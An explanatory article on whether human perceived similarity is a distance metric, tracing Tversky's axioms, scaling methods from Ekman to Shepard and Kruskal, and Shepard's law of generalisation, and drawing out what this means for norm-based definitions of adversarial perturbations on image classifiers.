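# Is human perceptual similarity a metric, and what follows for defining adversarial perturbations?

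## What would it mean for perceived similarity to be a metric?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model errs, even though the alteration should not matter by the chosen standard. The input is usually a photograph. For example, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a panda picture that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) had labeled correctly. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier now labels the picture as some other animal. According to a guide to attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025), two groups of researchers independently found in 2013 how to compute such alterations for neural networks and simpler models.

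The standard definition takes only a few symbols. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, d a distance between images, and ε (epsilon) the perturbation budget, the greatest distance from the original that the attacker may use. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the model's output for x′ is wrong.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) gives essentially this definition and adds the intuition behind it, that x′ is "almost indistinguishable" from x to a human observer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) lists three readings of "wrong": the model's answer for x′ differs from its answer for x, from the true class of x, or from the true class of x′. If the model was right about x, the first two readings coincide. The third agrees with them only if x′ still belongs to the same class as x, which the small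 distance is supposed to guarantee.

So d stands in for human perception. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes this substitution in two consecutive sentences. The first says that the two inputs seem identical to the human eye, and the second that, "mathematically speaking", the norm of their difference is very small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, were more explicit. They used three distances: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). They took these as reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance, but conceded that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly.

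That concession assumes that a perfect measure would still be a distance metric. Psychologists had been arguing about this assumption for decades.

### The three axioms

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical items, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. The psychologist Amos Tversky built the best-known case against assuming this of similarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, states the axioms for a dissimilarity d as follows:

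- Minimality: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0.
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- Triangle inequality: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Minimality requires every item to be at distance zero from itself, so all pairs of identical items should count as equally and maximally alike. Suppose an observer sees a plain black disc twice, then a dense scatter of dots twice, and is asked each time whether the two pictures were the same. The observer may well say "same" less reliably for the dots. If we measure similarity by the rate of "same" answers, that difference violates minimality, and Tversky notes that these rates do vary from stimulus to stimulus.

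Tversky's visual example against symmetry is an ellipse and a circle. People say that an ellipse is like a circle but seldom that a circle is like an ellipse, and he held that they also judge the ellipse to be more similar to the circle than the circle is to the ellipse.

A red square, a red circle and a blue circle can be used to test the triangle inequality. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) use these shapes in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* to point out that people hold several senses of similarity in mind at once. The red square and the red circle share a colour, the two circles share a shape, and the red square and the blue circle share neither. If an observer simply added the colour difference to the shape difference, the perceived distance between the red square and the blue circle would equal the sum of the other two distances, which the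 inequality allows. The inequality fails if that distance is greater than the sum, as it might be for an observer who notices what two things share and sees them as especially different when they share nothing.

Passing all three tests would establish very little. Tversky points out that a distance of 0 between identical items and 1 between any two different ones satisfies every axiom. A metric also doesn't have to fit into Euclidean space. Suppose one image is at distance 1 from each of three others, and those three are at distance 2 from one another. These distances satisfy every axiom, but they don't fit into a Euclidean space of any dimension, because the first image would have to be at the midpoint of all three pairs at once. *The Limited Place in Cognitive Space* (2025) describes a set of stimuli whose predicted similarities do not fit simply into Euclidean space, and reports that a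 spatial model distorts the similarities people perceive among them. This is evidence against Euclidean models of similarity, but it does not rule out other metrics.

### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers cannot measure perceived distance directly, so they give people a task and turn the answers into numbers. The tasks vary considerably.

The simplest way to measure perceived similarity is to ask people to rate it. In one experiment in Corter's *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* (1987), 51 students rated on a nine-point scale how similar the two ellipses looked in each of the 66 pairs from a set of twelve.

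A same–different task measures similarity by people's mistakes instead of their opinions. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch for one second, left a gap of a quarter of a second, showed a distorted version for another second and asked whether the two were the same. The more often people answer "same" to a pair that differs, the closer the pair is judged to be. In a similar procedure, the experimenter finds a discrimination threshold by varying the size of a difference, such as the strength of a blur, until the observer detects it at a set rate, say three times in four. Thresholds precisely measure small differences around one image, but they don't directly measure how far a panda is from a bus.

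In a triplet judgement, a person only has to say which of two images is closer to a reference. Zhang and colleagues collected most of their 484,000 judgements this way, at about three seconds each. In a variant, the person picks the odd one out of three. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) explain in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* that if someone rejects c from the set a, b, c, then a is closer to b than to c, and b is closer to a than to c.

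In a generalisation experiment, a person or an animal learns a response to one stimulus, and the experimenter records how often other stimuli produce the same response, without having to ask about similarity.

These procedures may not measure the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues worried that people in a triplet task can choose which respect of similarity to use, whereas a same–different trial has a correct answer. Corter found that different tasks gave conflicting results. He added stimuli nearly identical to a target to test whether this reduced the target's measured similarity to the other stimuli. Ratings and same–different errors showed no effect, but errors in naming a single stimulus did, which he attributed to how people choose among the available names.

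### Scales and link functions

The answers also differ in what arithmetic is meaningful. Narens (1981) classifies scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing information from the measurement. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is allowed, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 50 carry the same information. On an interval scale, one may multiply everything by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Differences can then be compared, but "twice as much" has no meaning. On a ratio scale, only multiplication by a positive number is allowed. Length is the standard example, since zero means no length and two lengths can be added.

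Triplet judgements are ordinal. Ratings are also ordinal, or interval if we assume that the step from 3 to 4 represents the same difference in similarity as the step from 7 to 8. Error rates have a true zero, but this makes them ratio measurements only of errors, not of perceptual distance. Converting them to distances requires a link function, an assumed rule that turns measured similarity into distance.

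The most influential link function comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who modelled similarity as exp(−distance), which falls exponentially as distance grows. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) observes that any similarity computed from a distance in this way inherits the constraints of the distance axioms. The exponential turns sums of distances into products of similarities, so the triangle inequality requires that, in the data, the similarity of a to c be at least the similarity of a to b times that of b to c.

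Whether the same similarity data satisfy the triangle inequality can depend on the rule used to convert similarity to distance. Suppose a and b have a measured similarity of 0.8, b and c also 0.8, and a and c 0.62, where 1 means identical. Under the exponential rule, the similarity of a and c must be at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the data violate the inequality. Under the simpler rule distance = 1 − similarity, the distances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.38, and the inequality holds.

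### Why the triangle inequality is so hard to refute

Suppose people rate the dissimilarity between a and b as 1, between b and c as 1, and between a and c as 5. These numbers violate the triangle inequality, since 5 > 1 + 1. But if the ratings form an interval scale, we can add the same constant to all of them without changing what they mean. Adding 3 gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy the inequality because 8 ≤ 4 + 4.

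For a finite set of items, adding a large enough constant k to every dissimilarity always removes violations of the triangle inequality. The direct distance grows by k and the two-step route by 2k, so a k equal to the worst violation is enough. Corter gives this argument but rightly warns that the constant may have to be so large, relative to the dissimilarities people reported, that the result is no longer psychologically plausible. In the example, a pair that was five times as dissimilar as its neighbours becomes only twice as dissimilar. A ratio scale allows only multiplication by a positive constant, which can't remove a violation, since doubling 1, 1 and 5 gives 2, 2 and 10, which still violates the inequality.

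We can freely add a constant to interval data only if the data omit comparisons of an item with itself, as they usually do. Corter remarks that many methods never collect these comparisons. If the same interval scale covered identical pairs, minimality would require their distances to be zero, which would fix the constant.

Ordinal data are even less able to rule out a metric. Victor and colleagues prove that any symmetric dissimilarity can be turned into a metric without changing the order of any pairs. One such transformation leaves zero at zero and replaces every other value u with 1 + u/(1 + u). All distances between different items then lie between 1 and 2, so any two sum to more than 2 and no third can exceed their sum. For example, distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate the triangle inequality, but they become 1.5, 1.5 and about 1.83, which satisfy it. The resulting metric describes perception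 poorly, since it puts a panda with one faintly altered pixel more than half as far from the original panda as a bus is. But its existence means that no number of triplet judgements can refute the triangle inequality without further assumptions.

However, the order of distances alone can refute symmetry. Suppose people find b closer than c when a is the reference, a closer than b when c is the reference, and c closer than a when b is the reference. If distance were the same in both directions, ab would be shorter than ac, ac shorter than bc, and bc shorter than ab, which is impossible. Victor and colleagues base a test of symmetry on this pattern.

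We can thus say whether perceived similarity is a metric only for a given combination of the task that produced the numbers and the link function that turned them into distances. But the basic definition of an adversarial example depends only on which images lie within ε of x, and an order-preserving change to d leaves that set unchanged if ε is transformed in the same way. The triangle inequality starts to matter when a robustness proof adds distances together.

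### Looking the same is not transitive

The fact that "looks the same as" is not transitive does not rule out a perceptual metric, though it is commonly and mistakenly used as an argument against one. For example, if three grey patches a, b and c are each slightly lighter than the last, it can happen that nobody can tell a from b, or b from c, yet people can tell a from c.

Perceptual distance can satisfy the triangle inequality even when indistinguishability is not transitive. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) posit a true perceptual distance, which is how different two images appear to people, and a threshold at or below which the images are indistinguishable. Suppose the threshold is 1, patches a and b are 0.6 apart, b and c are 0.6 apart, and a and c are 1.2 apart. Then people can't distinguish a from b or b from c, but they can distinguish a from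 c. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which would fail only if a and c were more than 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 apart.

The grey patches do rule out giving every indistinguishable pair a distance of zero. Mathematicians allow a distance of zero between different items, and call such a distance a pseudometric, but it must still obey the triangle inequality. If a to b is 0 and b to c is 0, then a to c is 0. A long enough chain of invisible steps would therefore put black at distance zero from white. To avoid this, a perceptual distance has to give some positive value to differences too small to see, such as the changes to the lowest-order bit of each pixel that Carlini and Wagner used to fool an ImageNet classifier, which no viewer can detect. A separate threshold then determines which differences are visible.

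The threshold may not be the same everywhere, as Laidlaw and colleagues allow. In that case, "indistinguishable from" can be asymmetric even though the distance is symmetric. If x has a threshold of 1, x′ has a threshold of 0.8, and the distance between them is 0.9, that distance is within the threshold for x but exceeds the threshold for x′.

### Three things "perceptually close" can mean

Much of the trouble with d comes from using one number for several relations between images. People who call two images perceptually close may mean that nobody can tell them apart, that they look similar, or that viewers think they show the same kind of thing.

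Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make nearly the same distinctions from the attacker's side. An indistinguishable perturbation is one that a human cannot detect even with the original for comparison. A content-preserving perturbation can be as visible as the attacker likes, as long as a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person. A content-constrained input can be anything with the required content, such as a picture of some cat, and need not start from an original. They criticize much of the field for treating norms as proxies for perception and assuming that the attacker must be stealthy.

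Each meaning needs its own task. Same–different trials and thresholds test whether people can tell two images apart, ratings and triplets measure how similar the images look, and naming shows what people think the images depict. A good score on one task does not guarantee a good score on another. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports scores on LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. The average score rises from 0.09 when each colour value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255 to 0.40 when it may change by up to 32. *RAID* avoids calling even the mildest setting imperceptible, because a low score shows only that measured distortion is low.

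The relations also differ in that being the same kind of thing is transitive, at least when every image gets exactly one label, while being indistinguishable is not, as the grey patches showed. If a and b are both cats and b and c are both cats, then a and c are both cats. A distance of 0 within a class and 1 between classes is then a pseudometric, though it puts every cat picture at distance 0 from every other.

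Loose wording easily hides these differences. NIST writes that perturbations need to be so small that a human still recognises the image correctly, which implies that recognition depends on the change being small. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of pirates who stream a boxing match and crop the picture or film it off a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see the change but still recognise the match.

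## How did psychologists come to model similarity with inner products and distances?

Psychologists had long imagined stimuli as points in a space, with similar ones close together. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, quotes Shepard tracing the idea to Isaac Newton. But nobody had a fully workable way to build such a space from people's judgements until the early 1950s. Two approaches then developed in parallel. Gösta Ekman's group in Stockholm treated each stimulus as a vector, an arrow from a fixed origin, and computed the similarity of two stimuli from their vectors. The American psychologist Warren Torgerson treated judgements as estimates of the distance between two points.

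### Ekman's vectors

The basic quantity in the vector approach is the inner product. For vectors a and b it is

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = |a| |b| cos θ,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are coordinates, |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows, and θ is the angle between them. A model can take similarity to be the inner product itself, the angle alone (usually through its cosine), or a projection, which is the length of the shadow that one arrow casts on the line through the other.

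Suppose vectors a and b have lengths 1 and 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5. The projection of b onto a has length 1.5, but the projection of a onto b has length 0.5, so similarity measured by projection is asymmetric. The inner product is symmetric, but it is 1.5 for a with b and 1 for a with itself. By that measure a is more similar to b than to itself, which violates minimality. The angle avoids both problems because it does not depend on length.

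Ekman's best-known data come from a 1954 study of colour, the main example in Groenen and van de Velden's *Multidimensional Scaling* (2004). Thirty-one people rated the similarity of every pair of 14 colours, from violet (a wavelength of 434 nanometres) to red (674). According to RDocumentation, a site of manuals for the statistics language R, the scale ran from 0 for no similarity to 4 for identical, and the average ratings were divided by 4. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a dissimilarity. The violet at 434 has a dissimilarity of 0.14 to its neighbour at 445, 0.98 to the yellow at 584, and 0.84 to the red at 674. People therefore rated violet as slightly more similar to red, at the other end of the spectrum, than to yellow.

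Ekman used factor analysis, which treats the similarities as inner products, to look for a few dimensions that reproduce them. He found five factors: violet, blue, green, yellow and red. When Groenen and van de Velden model the same data with distances, the colours form a circle in two dimensions.

Much of this difference comes from the geometry. The colours at 445, 504, 584 and 651 nanometres have similarities of 0.20 or less to one another. If similarity is an inner product, these low values mean that the four colours' arrows are all nearly at right angles to one another, which takes four dimensions. In a distance model, the colours can be four points on a flat circle, all fairly far apart, though not equally far.

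The colour data also come close to satisfying the triangle inequality as they stand. With dissimilarity as the distance, only one of the 364 sets of three colours violates it. The distance from 600 to 674 is 0.72, but the distances from 600 to 610 and from 610 to 674 add up to only 0.71. This is a lenient test, though, because 75 of the 91 dissimilarities are above 0.5, and any two of those add up to more than the largest value on the scale.

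Carroll and Arabie (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, describe Ekman's "content model" as probably the best-known inner-product model of similarity after factor analysis. They report that it lost popularity during the 1970s, when Lennart Sjöberg argued strongly for distance models instead.

### Torgerson's step from distances to inner products

Torgerson set out his method of multidimensional scaling in a 1951 dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*, and published it the following year. Multidimensional scaling methods place stimuli in a space so that the distances between them reproduce similarity data. Torgerson's observers made triplet judgements, and he used the proportions of their choices to calculate distances that were correct except for an unknown constant added to all of them. He estimated the constant, then worked out how many dimensions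 the distances needed and where each stimulus lay. As with the ratings that Corter discussed, the size of this constant determines whether the distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

To get from distances to coordinates, Torgerson extended a result that Gale Young and Alston Householder had published in 1938. Choose one stimulus, b, as the origin. The inner product of any two others then follows from the three distances among them:

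a · c = ½ [d(a, b)² + d(b, c)² − d(a, c)²]

This is the law of cosines, rearranged. Suppose a and c are each at distance 1 from b and at distance 2 from each other. The formula gives ½(1 + 1 − 4) = −1. Two arrows of length 1 have an inner product of −1 only if they point in opposite directions, so the three stimuli lie on a straight line with b in the middle. A distance of 3 between a and c would violate the triangle inequality, and the formula would then give −3.5, which is impossible for two arrows of length 1.

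Real judgements contain errors, and an origin at one stimulus would spread that stimulus's errors across the whole map. Torgerson therefore put the origin at the average position of all the stimuli. The inner product of stimuli i and j becomes

−½ [d(i, j)² − rᵢ − rⱼ + m],

where rᵢ is the average squared distance from i to every stimulus, including itself, and m is the average of all these squared distances. For the three stimuli on a line, rₐ and r_c are both 5/3, r_b is 2/3 and m is 4/3. The inner product is then 1 for a with itself, −1 for a with c, and 0 for every pair that includes b. The positions −1, 0 and 1 reproduce these values.

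With more stimuli, an eigenvalue decomposition finds the coordinates, and the researcher keeps only the dimensions that contribute most. Psychologists now call this method classical scaling. Because dropping a dimension can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, the method tends to underestimate the dissimilarities it starts from, as Meulman notes.

### Turning a cosine into a distance

Distances can also be computed from inner products. The squared distance between the tips of two arrows a and b is |a|² + |b|² − 2a · b. For the arrows of length 1 and 3, this gives 1 + 9 − 3 = 7, so the distance is about 2.65. Distances computed this way satisfy all the metric axioms, even though the inner product of the same two arrows violated minimality.

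If every arrow has length 1, the distance simplifies to √(2 − 2 cos θ). A common shortcut is to use 1 − cos θ and call it cosine distance, but this isn't a metric. Take three arrows of length 1 at 0, 45 and 90 degrees:

| Measure | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Sum of the two steps | 0° to 90° directly | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cos θ | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 | fails |
| √(2 − 2 cos θ) | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 | holds |
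| θ | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° | holds, with equality |

The shortcut 1 − cos θ is not a metric because it is half the square of the straight-line distance, and squaring increases long distances relative to short ones. *Similarity metrics within a point of view*, a paper on measuring similarity between words and documents, notes that the angle is a metric. All three measures rank pairs of arrows in the same order, so we can't use triplet judgements to find out which one people use.

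### City blocks and straight lines

Torgerson's method assumes that distance is Euclidean, the length of a straight line. In 1950 Fred Attneave had already concluded that people judging certain geometric figures seem instead to add up the differences on each attribute. Both rules belong to a family named after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski:

d(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − y₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1

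For two figures that differ by 3 on one attribute and by 4 on another, p = 1 gives a distance of 7. This is called the city-block distance because it is the length of a walk along a street grid. Euclidean distance, with p = 2, gives 5. As p grows without limit, the distance approaches 4, the larger of the two differences. Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ distances are the cases p = 2 and infinite p, with pixel values in place of perceived attributes. Values of p below 1 break the triangle inequality. With p = ½, two figures that differ by 1 on each of two attributes are 4 apart, but changing one attribute at a time gives two distances of 1, which add up to only 2.

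By the early 1960s several psychologists, including Torgerson, Attneave and Shepard, had suggested that the right value of p depends on whether people can attend to each attribute separately. They can do this with size and angle, which are called separable dimensions, but they perceive hue and saturation together, so these are called integral dimensions.

Hyman and Well (1968), in *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, tested the suggestion by making colour attributes separable. Some of their cards had a single red patch that varied in lightness and strength of colour. Others had two patches, with lightness varying only on the left and strength only on the right. They also used circles that varied in size, each with one radius drawn in at a varying angle. Eight people slid cards towards a standard card to show how similar they looked.

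Hyman and Well then fitted a Euclidean map to each person's judgements and examined the errors. On their index, a perfectly Euclidean observer would score 0 and a perfect city-block observer 4.0. The median was 0.9 for single patches and between 3.6 and 4.0 for the other seven sets of cards, including the split colour cards. So people judged the same two colour attributes differently when the attributes were on separate patches.

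One participant had noticed that each attribute of the circles took only four values, and had started counting steps instead of judging appearance. Hyman and Well ran a second experiment with fewer sessions and, for most participants, no more than three cards in view. Among the 12 people in their main analysis who used this procedure, the median was still low for single patches (0.4), but fell to 2.7 for split colour cards and 1.6 for single circles. The contrast was weaker but still present, and Hyman and Well suggested that the rules for combining differences form a continuum.

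Suppose people judge dissimilarity by city-block distance. If a and c differ on two attributes, and b matches a on one and c on the other, then the distance from a to c equals the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. If people exaggerated the difference even slightly when two things differ on both attributes, their judgements would violate the triangle inequality.

Every Minkowski distance also assumes that the contribution of one attribute does not depend on the value of another. Carroll and Arabie report two studies in which people's judgments of rectangles failed tests of this assumption. In one of those studies, judgments of papers that varied in area and brightness passed. Carroll and Arabie concluded in 1980 that such tests gave distance models no strong support. They were more impressed by work on analogies. If a is to b as c is to x, a spatial model predicts that the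 four items form a parallelogram. David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson found in 1973 that a map made beforehand from similarity data predicted people's answers to such analogies.

### Why scaling became ordinal

Torgerson's method requires numbers that are proportional to distance, or become so when a constant is added. Shepard did not want to assume this. He was studying the generalisation gradient, which describes how the tendency to give a learned response to a new stimulus falls as the new stimulus becomes less like the original. Groenen and Borg (2013) explain in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* that he wanted to discover the shape of this gradient from data. He could not do that with a method that required him to choose the shape in advance.

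Shepard (1962), in *The analysis of proximities*, used only the order of the similarities. His computer program at Bell Laboratories moved points until the most similar pair was closest together, the next most similar pair was next closest, and so on, in as few dimensions as possible. He recalled that it first reached a stable arrangement on 17 March 1961.

With enough stimuli, the rank order of the distances between them can be enough to determine a map quite precisely. Placing Ekman's 14 colours in a plane takes only 28 coordinates, while the order of the 91 distances between them involves 4,095 comparisons of one distance with another.

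Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal turned the idea into a statistical procedure in 1964. Suppose a trial map has distances of 2, 5 and 4 for three pairs, listed from most to least similar. The last two are in the wrong order. Kruskal's procedure finds the closest sequence of numbers that never decreases, here 2, 4.5 and 4.5, and adds up the squared differences between these numbers and the map's distances, which gives 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This sum is the raw form of a measure he called stress. The procedure then moves the points to reduce the stress, recomputes the target numbers, and repeats until it can't improve the fit.

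When Groenen and van de Velden require distances to be proportional to Ekman's colour dissimilarities, the errors all go in one direction for small dissimilarities and in the other for large ones. Ordinal scaling, which drops the requirement of proportionality, removes this pattern, so the relation between rated dissimilarity and distance is probably curved.

However, a good map is poor evidence that similarity is a metric, because the distances on it obey the axioms even if the judgements did not. Groenen and Borg illustrate this with a 1957 experiment in which Ernst Rothkopf asked 598 people who did not know Morse code whether two signals were the same. For B and D, 62% of answers were "same" in one order and 31% in the other. The rate also differed between pairs of identical signals, at 84% for B and 92% for A. Before making the map, the analyst averages the two orders and discards the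 identical pairs, which removes every violation of symmetry and minimality.

### Inner products return

Inner products came back into use in models of odd-one-out choices. In 2020 Martin Hebart and colleagues published a model called SPoSE, fitted to about 1.5 million choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. Each object has a score of zero or more on each of 49 dimensions, and the similarity of two objects is the inner product of their scores. For any three objects, the model assigns each pair a probability of being judged the most similar, which leaves the third object as the odd one out. This probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the pair's inner product. If the three inner products are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

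No score is negative, so one dimension can't cancel another. Sharing a property makes two objects more similar, and each dimension tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as being an animal or being round. The axes of an ordinary scaling map are harder to interpret, because rotating a Euclidean map leaves all its distances unchanged.

*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach from odd-one-out choices to any table of similarities, even one with many gaps. The method hides some entries, fits non-negative scores to the rest, and chooses the number of dimensions that best predicts the hidden entries. Mahner, Lam and colleagues applied it to human judgements, brain recordings and neural networks, and needed between 2 and 268 dimensions. In the datasets with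 few gaps, the inner products accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in similarity.

These models are symmetric, and Mahner and colleagues require a symmetric table as input. But the models don't force objects to have arrows of equal length, so an object can again be more similar to another object than to itself. Odd-one-out trials don't test this, because the three objects are always different, so predicting these choices well doesn't show that similarity obeys minimality.

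### Comparing people with vision-language models

Researchers still use ordinal scaling, now partly to compare people with AI models. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked several models that take both images and text to rate the similarity of rocks from 1 to 9, using 360 photographs, or 64,620 pairs. For each model, they placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched that space to match one built earlier from human ratings.

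The aligned positions for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red–green hue. The hue correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave GPT-4o's space two more dimensions before aligning it. These correlations show that GPT-4o and people use similar attributes, but not that they weight them equally or perceive the same distances, because the alignment can stretch each dimension separately.

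Sanders and colleagues also used the spaces to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. They assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, as Shepard had proposed. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4, a model from Meta, predicted people's choices better than the space from human ratings did. This may be partly because the human ratings were noisier, since most pairs had been rated by only one or two people.

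## What is Shepard's law of generalisation, and how well does it hold?

Ordinal scaling let Shepard plot the generalisation gradient without choosing its shape in advance. Pavlov's dogs, trained to expect food after one sound, also salivated at other sounds, and salivated more when the pitch was closer to the original. But gradients plotted against physical measurements had no common shape. Responses fell off at different rates for different stimuli and species, and sometimes rose again. Hong (2023), in *Universal law of generalization (1)*, a guide to Shepard's work, mentions two such rises, one between tones an octave apart and the other between hues at opposite ends of the spectrum.

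Shepard separated two rules. The first maps a physical quantity, such as wavelength, to a position in perceptual space, and it may be irregular and may differ between species. The second relates generalisation to distance in that space, and he proposed that it is always the same. Scaling Ekman's data produces a colour circle on which violet is closer to red than to yellow, which explains the rise in generalisation at the end of the spectrum.

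*Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (Shepard, 1987) proposes a law with two parts. Generalisation from one stimulus to another falls approximately as exp(−d), where d is the distance between them in perceptual space. That distance is city-block if the dimensions are separable, like size and angle, and Euclidean if they are integral, like lightness and saturation. Under exp(−d), generalisation falls by about 63% with each unit of distance, to 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3.

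### From confusions to a curve

Shepard had introduced the exponential thirty years earlier, in a 1957 model of identification experiments. In these experiments, people learn a separate response to each stimulus and sometimes give the response for a different stimulus. He assumed that the chance of confusing two stimuli falls exponentially with the distance between them. In 1958 he published a derivation of the gradient from a model of memory traces, and experimental tests of the 1957 model.

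Raw confusion rates also depend on people's liking for particular responses. To remove this bias, Shepard combined four rates into one measure of generalisation:

g(i, j) = √[ p(i, j) p(j, i) / ( p(i, i) p(j, j) ) ]

Here p(i, j) is how often people answer stimulus i with the response for j. Suppose they identify i correctly 80% of the time and j 60% of the time. They answer i with j's response 6% of the time, and j with i's response 20% of the time. Then g = √(0.012/0.48), or about 0.16. If each rate is proportional to the similarity of the two stimuli times a bias towards the response, the biases cancel and g is the similarity.

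For each of twelve data sets, Shepard gave these values to an ordinal scaling program and plotted each g against the distance on the resulting map. The data sets included speech sounds, circles of different sizes, and spectral colours seen by people and by pigeons (Chater and Vitányi, 2003, *The generalized universal law of generalization*). All the curves fell steadily, generally flattened out as they fell, and came close to a simple exponential, although the program required only that they fall.

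Applying the law also changes the calculated distances between stimuli. If distance is 1 − similarity, the yellow in Ekman's data is only slightly farther from violet than the red is (0.98 versus 0.84). If similarity is instead exp(−distance), the same similarities of 0.02 and 0.16 give distances of 3.91 and 1.83, so the yellow is more than twice as far from violet as the red is. Small errors in the ratings then have a large effect on large distances. A similarity of 0.03 instead of 0.02 would reduce the yellow's distance from 3.91 to 3.51.

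### Why the curve should be exponential

Shepard regarded generalisation as an inference, not a failure to tell things apart. Someone who enjoyed a red apple may expect a green one to taste good too, even though they can see the difference. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain the reasoning behind the law. Whether a plant is edible depends on what kind of plant it is, and each kind occupies some region of perceptual space. An animal that has safely eaten one plant knows one point in that region but not the region's location or size, so it has to estimate the chance that the region also includes the next plant.

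Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths give a one-dimensional example. A doctor finds a hormone level of 60 in one healthy patient and wants to know whether 70 is healthy too. Assume that healthy levels form an unbroken range of length s, and that all positions of this range are equally likely. If s is 20, a range that includes 60 can start anywhere from 40 to 60. It includes 70 only if it starts at 50 or above, so the chance is one half. In general, a range of length s that includes the first stimulus also includes one at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s.

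The doctor does not know s, so the next step is to average over the possible lengths, weighting each by its probability density p(s):

g(d) = ∫ p(s) (1 − d/s) ds, taken from s = d to infinity.

Shepard's preferred density is p(s) = μ²s·exp(−μs), which has a mean of 2/μ. Its factor s cancels the s in the denominator:

g(d) = ∫ μ²(s − d) exp(−μs) ds = exp(−μd).

The last step follows from substituting t for s − d. This brings a factor of exp(−μd) outside the integral and leaves the integral of μ²t·exp(−μt) from zero to infinity, which is 1. If the mean length is 20, μ is 0.1 and the chance that 70 is healthy is exp(−1), or 37%.

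Shepard's density can be derived from the average size of regions in general. Someone who knows only this average should assume that sizes follow an exponential distribution, μ·exp(−μs), because it has the greatest entropy for a given mean and so adds the least information. But a large region is more likely than a small one to include the first stimulus. Multiplying the exponential distribution by s accounts for this, and rescaling the result to integrate to 1 gives Shepard's density.

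Other assumptions about the size of the ranges make little difference to the curve, unless all the ranges have nearly the same length. The table gives g(d) under four assumptions, each with the same mean length m among ranges that include the first stimulus.

| Lengths of the possible ranges | d = m/4 | d = m/2 | d = m | d = 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to m | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 2m, equally likely | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
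| Exponential distribution | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Shepard's density | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

For every choice of p(s), differentiating g twice gives g″(d) = p(d)/d, which is never negative. The curve can therefore be straight or flatten out as it falls, but it cannot steepen. A bell-shaped gradient starts flat and then steepens, so the theory cannot produce one unless something is added to it.

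The law also depends on measuring distance in the right space. Shepard and Kannappan suppose that natural selection shaped perceptual space so that the regions of natural kinds are not, on average, stretched in any particular direction, and that learning may then adjust the space. They simulated this learning with a small neural network and 20 stimuli in a row. They trained the network on ten responses in turn, each to the same five neighbouring stimuli and none of the others. When it then learned a new response to one of the five, it generalised less across the edges of the group than it had before. If people learn in a similar way, the perceptual distance between two things depends partly on which distinctions a person has practised.

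### Two attributes

The choice between city-block and Euclidean distance comes from the same reasoning. Let the region be a rectangle, with one side for each attribute. If the lengths of the two sides are independent, the chance that the region covers a second stimulus is the product of the chances for each attribute. With Shepard's density on both sides, that is

exp(−μd₁) × exp(−μd₂) = exp(−μ(d₁ + d₂)),

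where d₁ and d₂ are the differences on the two attributes. Their sum is the city-block distance.

Suppose that a kind that varies widely on one attribute also varies widely on the other. In the extreme case, every region is a square. Suppose also that the side of the square has an exponential distribution, weighted by area because larger squares are more likely to include the first stimulus. With 1/μ as the unit of length, a stimulus that differs by 2 on one attribute then gets the same generalisation as one that differs by about 1.31 on both. The equivalent difference on both attributes would be 1 under city-block distance and 1.41 under Euclidean distance. So correlated sides bring the distance close to Euclidean even when the regions have corners.

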